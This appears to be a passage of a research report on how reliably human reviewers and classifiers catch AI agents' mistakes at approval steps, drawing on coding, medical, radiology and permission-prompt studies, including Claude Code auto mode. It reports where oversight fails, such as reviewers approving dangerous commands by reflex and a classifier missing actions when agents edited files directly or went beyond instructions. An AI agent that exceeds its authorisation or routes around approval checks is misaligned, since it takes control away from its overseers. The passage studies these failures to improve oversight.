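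It takes less work to plant errors of each kind and weight the results by how often the agent makes them. In the example, the reviewer catches 90% of errors on easy payments and 30% on hard ones. Since 90% of the agent's errors are on hard payments, the weighted catch rate is 36%, which matches the true rate. Broad categories may be enough. When Littlewood and colleagues sorted the railway faults from both programs into just two types, they got a covariance of −0.018, close to the −0.017 calculated from the individual faults. Weighting corrects for the kinds of errors the agent makes, but planted errors may still be easier to catch than real ones if they come without the agent's own explanation.

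## How often people catch AI mistakes in controlled studies

The invoice reviewer's 60% catch rate is invented. Several experiments have measured how often people catch an AI system's mistakes when the researchers know which outputs are wrong, and most found rates below 60%.

### A coding agent with silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew basic Python to build six small features with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, contained an error that made an automatic check fail in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the check in the remaining two. Participants had to pass the check before handing over their work, but were warned in the instructions that it covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. After three tasks,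 one of each kind, they saw how their solutions had performed, then did the other three.

One silent defect was in a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not expose it, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got in each case:

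| What the participant did | First round (36 cases) | Second round (35 cases) | Both rounds (71 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required test | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this sequence, which makes 28 in total.

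In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never checked anything specific to the task. In six of these, they relied on the required test alone, and in the other 23 they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In five more failures, participants investigated a plausible but unrelated risk. In another five, they had output that exposed the defect but did not understand it. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A reviewer at an approval step only has to recognise a problem, so the equivalent catch rate over both rounds is closer to 45% than to the 39% who fixed the defect.

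Participants did some extra checking in about nine in ten cases in both rounds, so the improvement came mostly from choosing better checks and interpreting the results better. Seeing their first-round results probably helped. One participant said that failing a task "made me think that there might be a trap". People who approve agents' actions at work are rarely shown their mistakes after every three decisions, so the first-round rate may be the better guide to ordinary conditions. But another participant made less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

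In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants gave a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 that the solution met every requirement. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so asking reviewers how sure they were would not have identified the bad reviews. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where people fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes where they didn't, although fixing a defect itself takes time. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but these groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

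A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect came straight after a task with a failed check, participants fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came between the two, they fixed 1 of 11 (9%). The second figure comes from only six people, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 0% to 41% even if the 11 cases are treated as independent. The tasks also differed in difficulty, though the gap remained after adjusting for this. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, people reviewing an agent that is usually right would soon lose the caution they gained from its last visible mistake.

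### Doctors and programmers

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained serious errors. One attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, at least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the erroneous drafts unedited. So for each of these drafts, at least a fifth of the physicians must have made edits but left the error in.

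In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, physicians caught about a third of the errors on average. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and 90% said they trusted the AI's work. The estimate is rough because the study included only 20 physicians and four errors. The study also doesn't show that the drafts caused the misses, since a busy doctor might have overlooked the signs of ketoacidosis without any draft.

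Unlike the two catch rates above, the one in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) comes with a false-rejection rate. In the experiment, 86 programmers looked at short Python functions, each with an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks a stated rule, and judged whether the assertion was right for the function. The researchers had one correct and one incorrect assertion for each of 26 functions. Older GPT models wrote all of the assertions, so the errors were the models' own.

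The programmers rejected 49% of the incorrect assertions and 26% of the correct ones. By the equal-spread formulas, this gives a *d′* of about 0.6, compared with 1.9 for the invoice reviewer. The programmers' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they judged it correctly. For a function that returns the elements common to two lists, 92% accepted the correct assertion, but only 10% rejected the incorrect one, which failed when a list contained duplicates.

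Comments explaining the assertions did not improve accuracy overall, and comments that left out part of the rule made people more confident than no comment did. An interface tested in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) similarly made people more confident and helped them find errors faster, but did not meaningfully affect their accuracy. Experience did not predict accuracy in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues. However, reading assertions is an unusual task, and a developer may be better at judging an everyday command.

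### Automation bias

People may miss an AI system's error because it would be hard to find even if a person had made it. They may also miss it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion despite evidence against it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, researchers first described this bias in aviation.

A study can separate automation bias from ordinary difficulty only by comparing how people judge the same cases with and without the system's wrong answers. If reviewers catch 70% of errors when working alone and 40% after seeing the wrong answers, difficulty accounts for the 30% they miss alone, and the wrong answers account for the 30-point drop. Without the 70% figure, the 40% catch rate could be due to either. The experiments with the coding agent, the patient messages and the assertions all lack this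 comparison.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 breast X-rays with help from a supposed AI system. For each X-ray, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting findings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, which let the researchers compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions.

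| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that the groups averaged 5 months, 13 months and nearly 11 years of experience with mammograms. Experience reduced the drop but did not prevent it.

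Differences between people cannot explain the drop, because the same radiologists saw both kinds of suggestion. But nobody read the X-rays without a suggestion, so the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of the X-rays correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 40. Each radiologist also saw the right and wrong suggestions on different X-rays, which may have differed in difficulty. Sánchez adds that the system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use and that no patient's care depended on the ratings.

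In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) had 20 radiology trainees read 15 written breast-imaging cases. Each case came with an AI estimate of the cancer risk, which was accurate for some trainees and badly wrong for others. Early-stage trainees chose the right next step in 77% of cases with an accurate estimate and 45% with a wrong one. Advanced trainees did so in 91% and 89%. The cases were fictional text and each group had only ten people, but the result suggests that reviewers who know the subject well can sometimes resist bad advice almost completely.

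Only one of these imaging studies also had people work without AI. In *Automation bias in action*, ten readers from the breast-screening programme of Britain's National Health Service read 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, according to eye-tracking, readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The test contained an unusually large share of AI mistakes, and everyone worked alone first. But the mistakes came from a real system, and readers had found many of the missed cancers without its help. The closest parallel in an approval step is a risk filter that fails to mark a dangerous action, so the reviewer checks it less carefully.

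Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI system or a human expert, so the problem may not be limited to automation. In another trial, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI still reasoned less accurately when a language model's suggestions contained serious errors. Because everyone in that trial had the training, we can't tell from it whether the training reduced the harm.

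AI help can still improve people's work overall. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial with more than 100,000 women in which readers using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The trial tested whether AI improves on human readers, but an approval step has to improve on an agent acting alone. Approving a sound action adds nothing, because the agent would have taken it anyway. The reviewer can help only by stopping bad actions, which automation bias makes reviewers more likely to miss.

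### The invoice example with measured catch rates

In the invoice example, 1% of payments are bad, a wrongly held payment costs $20 and a review costs $1. The next table replaces the reviewer's error rates with rates from the experiments. For the coding agent and the patient messages, it keeps the original false-rejection rate of 5%. For the radiologists, the false-rejection rate, *f*, is the share of correct suggestions they did not follow.

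| Reviewers | *h* | *f* | Value, large invoices | Value, small invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice reviewer | 60% | 5% | $58 | −$0.79 |
| Users of the coding agent, first round | 28% | 5% (assumed) | $26 | −$1.43 |
| Users of the coding agent, second round | 51% | 5% (assumed) | $49 | −$0.96 |
| Physicians editing messages | 33% | 5% (assumed) | $31 | −$1.32 |
| Programmers judging assertions | 49% | 26% | $43 | −$5.19 |
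| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | $15 | −$4.62 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | $41 | −$3.59 |

Any of these reviewers would be worth having on large invoices that would otherwise be paid without review, but even a coin toss would be worth $39 there. The inexperienced radiologists, with *h* and *f* both at about 20%, may have been no better than chance at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. Their true *h* may be higher, though, because some may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong category.

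Blocking all the large invoices would be cheaper than using any of these reviewers. With *f* at 5%, a reviewer has to catch at least 82% of bad payments to do better than blocking. At the coding-agent users' overall rate of 39%, review is cheapest only if a bad payment loses the company between about $500 and $2,900. Letting payments run is cheapest for smaller losses, and blocking them is cheapest for larger ones.

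Telling reviewers to be stricter would not solve this, because with a *d′* of 0.6 even the best criterion saves less than the $1 a review costs. For large invoices, the best criterion rejects about 99% of sound payments and saves only about 4 cents a payment compared with blocking everything. For small invoices, it approves almost everything and saves less than a cent compared with no review.

Automation bias alone can also remove much of a check's value. If seeing the agent's proposal lowered a reviewer's catch rate from 71% to 39%, as happened with the screening readers, the value of the check on a large invoice would fall from $69 to $37.

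These calculations may still overstate what a check is worth, because errors were common in all the experiments. Half of the assertions were wrong, as were 4 of the 18 patient messages. If rarer errors raised the programmers' cut-off as much as rarer targets raised the searchers' cut-off in Fleck and Mitroff's visual search experiment, a base rate of 1% would reduce the programmers' *h* from 49% to about 17% and their *f* from 26% to 6%. The check on a large invoice would then be worth about $15. Nobody has tested whether the shift carries over from pictures to code, so this is only a guess at its size.

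### Planted errors and an agent's own

The researchers planted the silent defects in the coding experiment, and the fix rate depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a scheduling function that wrongly merged back-to-back classes. With *f* at 5%, the check on a large invoice would be worth $73 at the first rate and only $6 at the second. The overall rate of 39% is an average over the six planted defects, and the rate for an agent's own errors could easily be closer to one end of the range. Dissanayake and colleagues did not expect such a large difference, because it had not appeared in their pilot test.

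Planted errors can be harder or easier to catch than an agent's typical mistakes. The silent defects all passed an automatic check, so they may resemble the errors left after a company filters out the obvious ones. But each was in a single short function that the participant had good reason to examine. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. The original error typically entered about 18% of the way through the run, most often as a bad decision or an invented fact. A person asked to approve a late step might see an action that follows sensibly from a mistake made much earlier.

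In 72% of those runs, the log contained evidence that contradicted the error before the run failed, and in most of these no agent acted on it. A language model did the classification, so the percentages depend on its judgement. Still, they suggest that a human reviewer could often find the evidence by reading the log. The coding experiment is less encouraging, since most of its failures came from not knowing what to check.

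Evidence on how often people catch agents' own errors is scarce. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments in which a person working with a team of AI agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' errors. These are not catch rates in the sense of *h*, because agents corrected many errors themselves, perhaps before the person could notice them. The person often caught problems that required scientific judgement or a look at the plotted results, while the agents tended to find faults through code and logs. That division of labour would help keep the covariance between the agents' errors and the person's misses low.

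Planted errors are more reliable for comparing review conditions than for estimating a catch rate. If two groups review the same defects, one with the agent's explanation and one without, the difference in catch rates shows how the explanation affects detection of those defects. To predict how often people will catch its own agent's errors, a company has to weight the planted errors by how common each kind is among its agent's errors and test people under the conditions of the real approval step. Participants in the coding experiment could spend ten minutes running examples, whereas a permission prompt, like those in a separate test with 1,053 people, may show only a command and a short description.

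## What a 97% approval rate says about permission prompts

Early in 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and by August Anthropic was reporting 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex. That may be true, but the approval rate cannot show it, because careful reviewers of a reliable agent would also approve nearly everything.

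### One number, three unknowns

As shares of all requests, a reviewer rejects *ph* that are bad and (1 − *p*)*f* that are sound. The approval rate is therefore

1 − [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

A 97% approval rate could come from a perfect reviewer when 3% of requests are bad, or from someone who rejects 3% of requests at random, however many are bad. Even if we knew that *p* was 1%, any catch rate *h* from 0% to 100% would be consistent with 97% approval, as long as *f* was between about 2% and 3%. The approval rate shows that users wrongly reject few sound requests, but it barely constrains *h*. Statisticians call this an identification problem. Data from another million prompts would make the estimate of the approval rate more precise but leave *h* as uncertain as before.

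The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous for the same reason. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions. The prompts probably changed too. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and about 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Rules remove routine requests from the count, and the least patient users leave it altogether by switching prompts off, so the two approval rates may cover different people and commands.

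Plans are a poor comparison because rejecting one is often a way of revising it. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked through plans with their agents, asking for reasons and adding detail, because changes at that stage saved repairs later. Most rarely watched the agent's individual steps. Plans also need changes far more often than commands need to be stopped. Still, the 39% figure shows that users will refuse an agent when they have a reason to.

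### How much an approval tells

A user who approves an action presumably wants to know how likely it still is to be bad. That chance is

*p*(1 − *h*) / [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose 1% of requested actions are bad, and the reviewer rejects 13.6% of the bad ones and 3% of the sound ones. The 13.6% comes from an experiment by Anthropic, described below. Approval then lowers the chance that an action is bad only from 1% to about 0.9%. A rejection is more informative, but only about one rejected action in 23 is bad.

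Mutual information combines both answers in one figure. It measures how much the reviewer's answer reduces uncertainty about whether the action is bad, on average, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. For an event with probability *q*, the uncertainty is

*S*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*)

If *r* is the share of requests the reviewer rejects, *ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*, the mutual information is

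*I* = *S*(*r*) − *pS*(*h*) − (1 − *p*)*S*(*f*)

It is zero when *h* equals *f*, because the reviewer's answer then doesn't depend on the action. All four reviewers in this table approve about 97% of requests. The last column uses the earlier example of database resets, where a bad reset costs $5,000, a wrong rejection $50 and a review $5.

| Reviewer | *p* | *h* | *f* | Approved actions that are bad | Information per answer | Value per reset |
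|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.19 bits | $145 |
| Good | 1% | 90% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.043 bits | $39 |
| Weak | 1% | 13.6% | 3% | 0.9% | 0.0015 bits | $0.30 |
| Useless | 1% | 3% | 3% | 1% | 0 bits | −$5 |

At a base rate of 1%, the uncertainty about each action is only 0.08 bits before review. The good reviewer removes about half of it, and the weak one removes about 2%. Mutual information doesn't account for stakes, so it cannot replace the value formula. For example, the weak reviewer would still be worth about $12 per payment on the large invoices, where a miss costs $10,000 and a review costs $1.

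### A dangerous command in an ordinary session

Measuring *h* requires cases already known to be bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its announcement and developers in a chart caption. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

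Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected the command (13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points). Auto mode, which uses a classifier instead of the user to review actions, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 137 of the 143 that testers rejected.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. With *f* at 3%, the check on a database reset would be worth about $2 at the 17% rejection rate and −$4 at the 5% rate. But a person who only glances at a prompt costs less than $5, so the real loss would be smaller or might disappear.

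Tiredness is an obvious explanation for the drop, and formal models of fatigue predict such a drop. But Anthropic does not report assigning session lengths at random. Testers who approve everything without reading get through prompts faster, so they would be overrepresented among those who reach a fiftieth prompt. Long sessions may also have involved different tasks. Randomizing the number of ordinary prompts before the dangerous one would separate these explanations.

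### Why so few testers objected

The testers had little to lose because they worked in an environment set up for the study. Someone who knows a machine is disposable may reasonably let an agent wipe it. Experiments on browser warnings had the same problem. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes a 2007 study in which 53% of 57 people continued past a security warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In a later experiment, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue.

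People caught far more in two other experiments where the actions were also simulated, so low stakes cannot be the whole explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied each of 18 actions an assistant proposed over a day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 20 volunteers reviewed 12 requests, half of them unsafe, each shown in a conventional prompt with a short description.

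| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | *h* | *f* | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| Anthropic | One prompt per session | 13.6% | 3% (assumed) | 0.8 |

The values of *d′* come from the equal-spread formulas. Anthropic's announcement gives no false-rejection rate for its testers, so the last row uses 3%, the share of prompts that ordinary users reject. Yan's participants had almost the same error rates as the imaginary invoice reviewer. If they kept those rates where only 1% of requests were bad, they would approve about 94% of requests, and a company looking only at that number might conclude that they were approving requests without checking them.

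The people in the two outside experiments had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. They read plain-language descriptions, saw bad requests often, and had no task other than judging requests, whereas the testers were trying to get some coding done. The catch rate of Yan's participants would fall from 60% to about 32% if only one request in 50 were bad, assuming rarity raised their criterion as much as it did in Fleck and Mitroff's search experiment. By this rough estimate, rarity could account for more than half of the gap. Anthropic's test is the most realistic of the three in how rarely bad requests appear, since a developer may go weeks without seeing a dangerous command.

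Catch rates also depend on which actions count as bad. In Yan's experiment, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travellers would welcome. Only 7 of 34 let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the phone call raises the overall catch rate to 68%. Some of the unsafe requests that Hossain and colleagues used were harder to recognise. For example, an agent might ask to send an approved auditor a file containing raw data that the user had said must not leave the company. If the commands in Anthropic's test were as clearly dangerous as the company says, this kind of difficulty does not explain its testers' mistakes.

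A user can read a command and still not know what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 user reports of trouble with agents and files. In 31 of them, the prompt gave the user too little information. One prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let actions run without approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

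Developers' attention to permission requests seems to vary a good deal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If they do, *h* for those actions could be well above what a 97% approval rate seems to suggest. However, people tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, and most of Anthropic's testers approved the kind of command that should have made them look harder.

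Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the agent and fewer interruptions let customers use it for longer. The company reports that users of auto mode on its team and enterprise plans complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for merging). The outside experiments are a reason not to treat 13.6% as a general measure of human review. But neither experiment tested people who are busy with other work and rarely see a dangerous command, so they are weaker evidence against 13.6% as an estimate for those people.

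### The classifier's own errors

In the version of auto mode that Anthropic described early in 2026, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which is a language model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, then reasons at length about any action it has flagged. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to approve an action. A human reviewer usually sees those explanations and can be persuaded by them.

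On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the quick stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5%, while the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage raised the classifier's miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true two-stage rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing from the test.

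In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Asking an agent to clean up a pull request, for instance, does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode was a large improvement for people who had turned prompts off, but arguably worse for those who carefully reviewed every action before approving it.

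*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the classifier on harder cases. The wording of its 128 requests, such as one to cancel the user's old computing jobs, left some doubt about how far the agent could go. Rules set in advance determined which jobs or files it was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe ones, partly because agents sometimes edited a project file directly when the usual command was missing, and auto mode does not check such edits.

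Even on the 160 actions it checked, the classifier did no better than chance, blocking 29.7% of the unsafe ones and 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their rates are not comparable with the 17% from Anthropic's real cases, because they designed their requests to be close to the limit of what the user had authorised. They also tested an early version of the classifier, and Anthropic has since given it more information about the environment it protects.

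For the database resets, the classifier would be worth about $44 a request with a catch rate of 89% and a false-rejection rate of 0.4%, ignoring its small running cost. With its error rates on the ambiguous requests, it would lose about $1 a request. Nobody tested human reviewers on those requests, so it is unclear whether people would do better. The 89% catch rate is for plainly dangerous commands, and an agent's real mistakes probably include both plainly dangerous and ambiguous ones.

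According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode has been the starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283. Approval rates for manual prompts will therefore increasingly come from people who chose to keep the prompts, and these people may be more careful than the users behind the 97% rate.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose users had agreed to share their data. A model scored how harmful each session's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manual approval sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every level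 of severity.

This evidence comes from real work, but the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode produced 63 seriously harmful sessions out of the same total. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented no more harm than manual approval. Auto mode sessions run longer, which could give the systems more minor things to flag. Users also choose their mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

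The grader is also a model, so its errors may overlap with the classifier's, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. Having people grade a random sample of all sessions, without knowing which mode each one used, would remove much of this uncertainty.

### Earlier prompts

Software makers faced the same question before AI agents. Windows Vista asked for approval before a program changed the system. Fathi reported in *User Account Control* (2008) that home users with administrator accounts approved 89% of these prompts, and 91% after an update. Microsoft worried that people were answering out of habit. A laboratory study was better evidence of this than the approval rate, because only 13% of participants could give specific details about why they were seeing a prompt. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2012 study that found a similar problem on phones, where few users paid attention to,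 or understood, the permissions that apps listed before installation.

Results for browser warnings are more encouraging. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox and found that users continued past only 9% to 23% of those about malicious software and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). Nearly all of these warnings were correct, so *p* was close to 100% and the share that users continued past is a direct estimate of 1 − *h*. Users therefore heeded 77% to 91% of warnings about real threats.

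The same study also contains a case like Claude Code's. Chrome users continued past 70.2% of warnings that a site's security certificate had failed a check. Such warnings often result from a badly configured server, which the browser usually cannot distinguish from an attack. Some of those users may have been careless and others right to continue, and we can't tell from the rate how many were which. Firefox users continued past only 33%, but Firefox required more clicks and remembered exceptions, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings.

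These findings are old, and the software has since changed. Unlike agents' prompts, the malware warnings filled the whole page and appeared only after the browser had flagged a site as dangerous. An agent that asks before every shell command gives its user hundreds of harmless requests.

### What prompts do besides catching errors

A prompt can be useful even when the user approves it, provided they read it, because it shows what the agent is doing. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 62.6% of practitioners had doubted whether an agent was taking the actions it claimed, and 67.3% were less willing to approve a request that did not fit the task. One developer described an agent that asked to delete a computer's entire C drive. Such a request is a sign that the agent has misunderstood something, and the user can then correct its whole approach. The value formula counts only the loss from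 the action in the prompt, so it leaves out later mistakes that the correction prevents.

Prompts also assign responsibility. In Dhanorkar et al., one developer reports reading and approving every line of an agent's code because coworkers making decisions about a larger system rely on that developer to know how it works. People may be more careful when they know in advance that they will have to answer for an action. But a record of approval is only weak evidence that someone exercised judgement. At the weak reviewer's error rates, an approved action is almost as likely to be bad as an unreviewed one, even though the log records who authorised it.

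Frequent prompts can also lead developers to change the software that causes them. Soon after Vista's release, 775,312 different programs and tasks were triggering its prompts. By August 2008 the number had fallen to 168,149, which Fathi attributes to developers updating software that had requested administrator rights unnecessarily. This made computers safer whether or not users read the prompts. Agent developers could likewise design agents that need fewer privileges, although Anthropic's main response so far has been to let a classifier answer most of the prompts.

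## How workload and time pressure change professional reviewers' decisions

Anthropic's testers rejected a dangerous command less often once they had answered 50 prompts, and fatigue is the obvious name for that. But the word covers at least four different changes. A reviewer may have less time for each case, may have been working for longer, may lose attention because almost nothing happens, or may drift towards whichever answer takes less effort. These changes need not affect *h* and *f* in the same way:

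| Change | Likely effect on sensitivity (*d′*) | Likely effect on the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per case | Falls, because the reviewer gathers less evidence | Depends on what the reviewer does when in doubt |
| More hours on the task | Little, in the best field study | A small rise, in the same study |
| Too little happening | Falls during lapses of attention | May rise as well |
| Drift towards the easy answer | None | Rises if approving is easier, falls if rejecting is easier |

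### Less time for each case

The US Patent Office gives examiners 10% to 15% less time per application with each promotion to a higher pay grade, which creates a natural experiment. For an application about artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade 7 has 45.1 hours and one at grade 14 has 23.4. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners do not simply receive better inventions.

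In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed about 9,000 examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications. The average examiner's grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at grade 14 than at grade 7, or 10.3 points higher after adjusting separately for years of experience. Examiners granted 68% of applications overall.

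Within a grade, examiners' grant rates eventually drifted down, then jumped at the next promotion, so experience alone does not explain the rise. Grant rates did not jump after ordinary pay rises, which leave the time allowance unchanged. The last two promotions also reduce supervision, but grant rates rose at the earlier ones too.

Frakes and Wasserman have two reasons to think that the grant rate rose because examiners approved more bad applications, not because they corrected an earlier habit of rejecting good ones. The rate alone fits either explanation, as a high approval rate does. But examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and issued fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work. The US patents they granted were also less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards but spend more on each application.

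In a later paper, *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) studied "secondary" drug patents, which cover features such as how a patient takes the drug. After an examiner was promoted, the chance that such a patent was valid fell by 10 percentage points, judged by indirect markers. The validity of patents on active ingredients did not fall, probably because examiners can search for a chemical structure quickly. When the Patent Office gave every examiner two more hours per application in 2010, the validity of secondary patents rose. That change involved no promotions, so it is good evidence that time itself matters.

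The drop after a promotion disappeared within a year. Examiners may have learned to do the same work faster. If so, testing reviewers just after their workload rises would exaggerate the lasting harm.

Having less time should reduce *d′*, and which kind of error increases depends on whether the reviewer holds *f* or *h* constant. Suppose the invoice reviewer picks up independent pieces of evidence at a steady rate. Then *d′* grows with the square root of the time spent, and halving the time lowers it from 1.9 to about 1.34. If the reviewer keeps *f* at 5%, *h* falls from 60% to 38%. If the reviewer keeps *h* at 60%, *f* rises from 5% to 14%. On large invoices, with the cost of a review also halved, the check is worth about $37 a payment if *f* is held constant and $57 if *h* is, compared with $58 before.

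Patent law makes the first case more likely for examiners, because an examiner who cannot state a reason for rejecting an application has to grant it. Approval prompts have no such rule, but a hurried user who sees nothing wrong will presumably click "Yes". Almost all the harm from haste would then be to *h*.

### Hours on the task

Long sessions harm accuracy less than many safety rules assume, at least in English breast screening. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the X-rays of more than a million women and the decisions of 360 specialists. Readers who read 200 cases without a 20-minute break recalled 4.66% of women for further tests at the start and 3.24% at the end, and their average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. They mostly raised fewer false alarms, and neither the share of cancers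 they found nor *d′* measurably changed.

The order of the cases does not explain this. In one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two specialists read each batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on. The pattern also appeared in sessions of every length, so it does not come from fast readers choosing long sessions.

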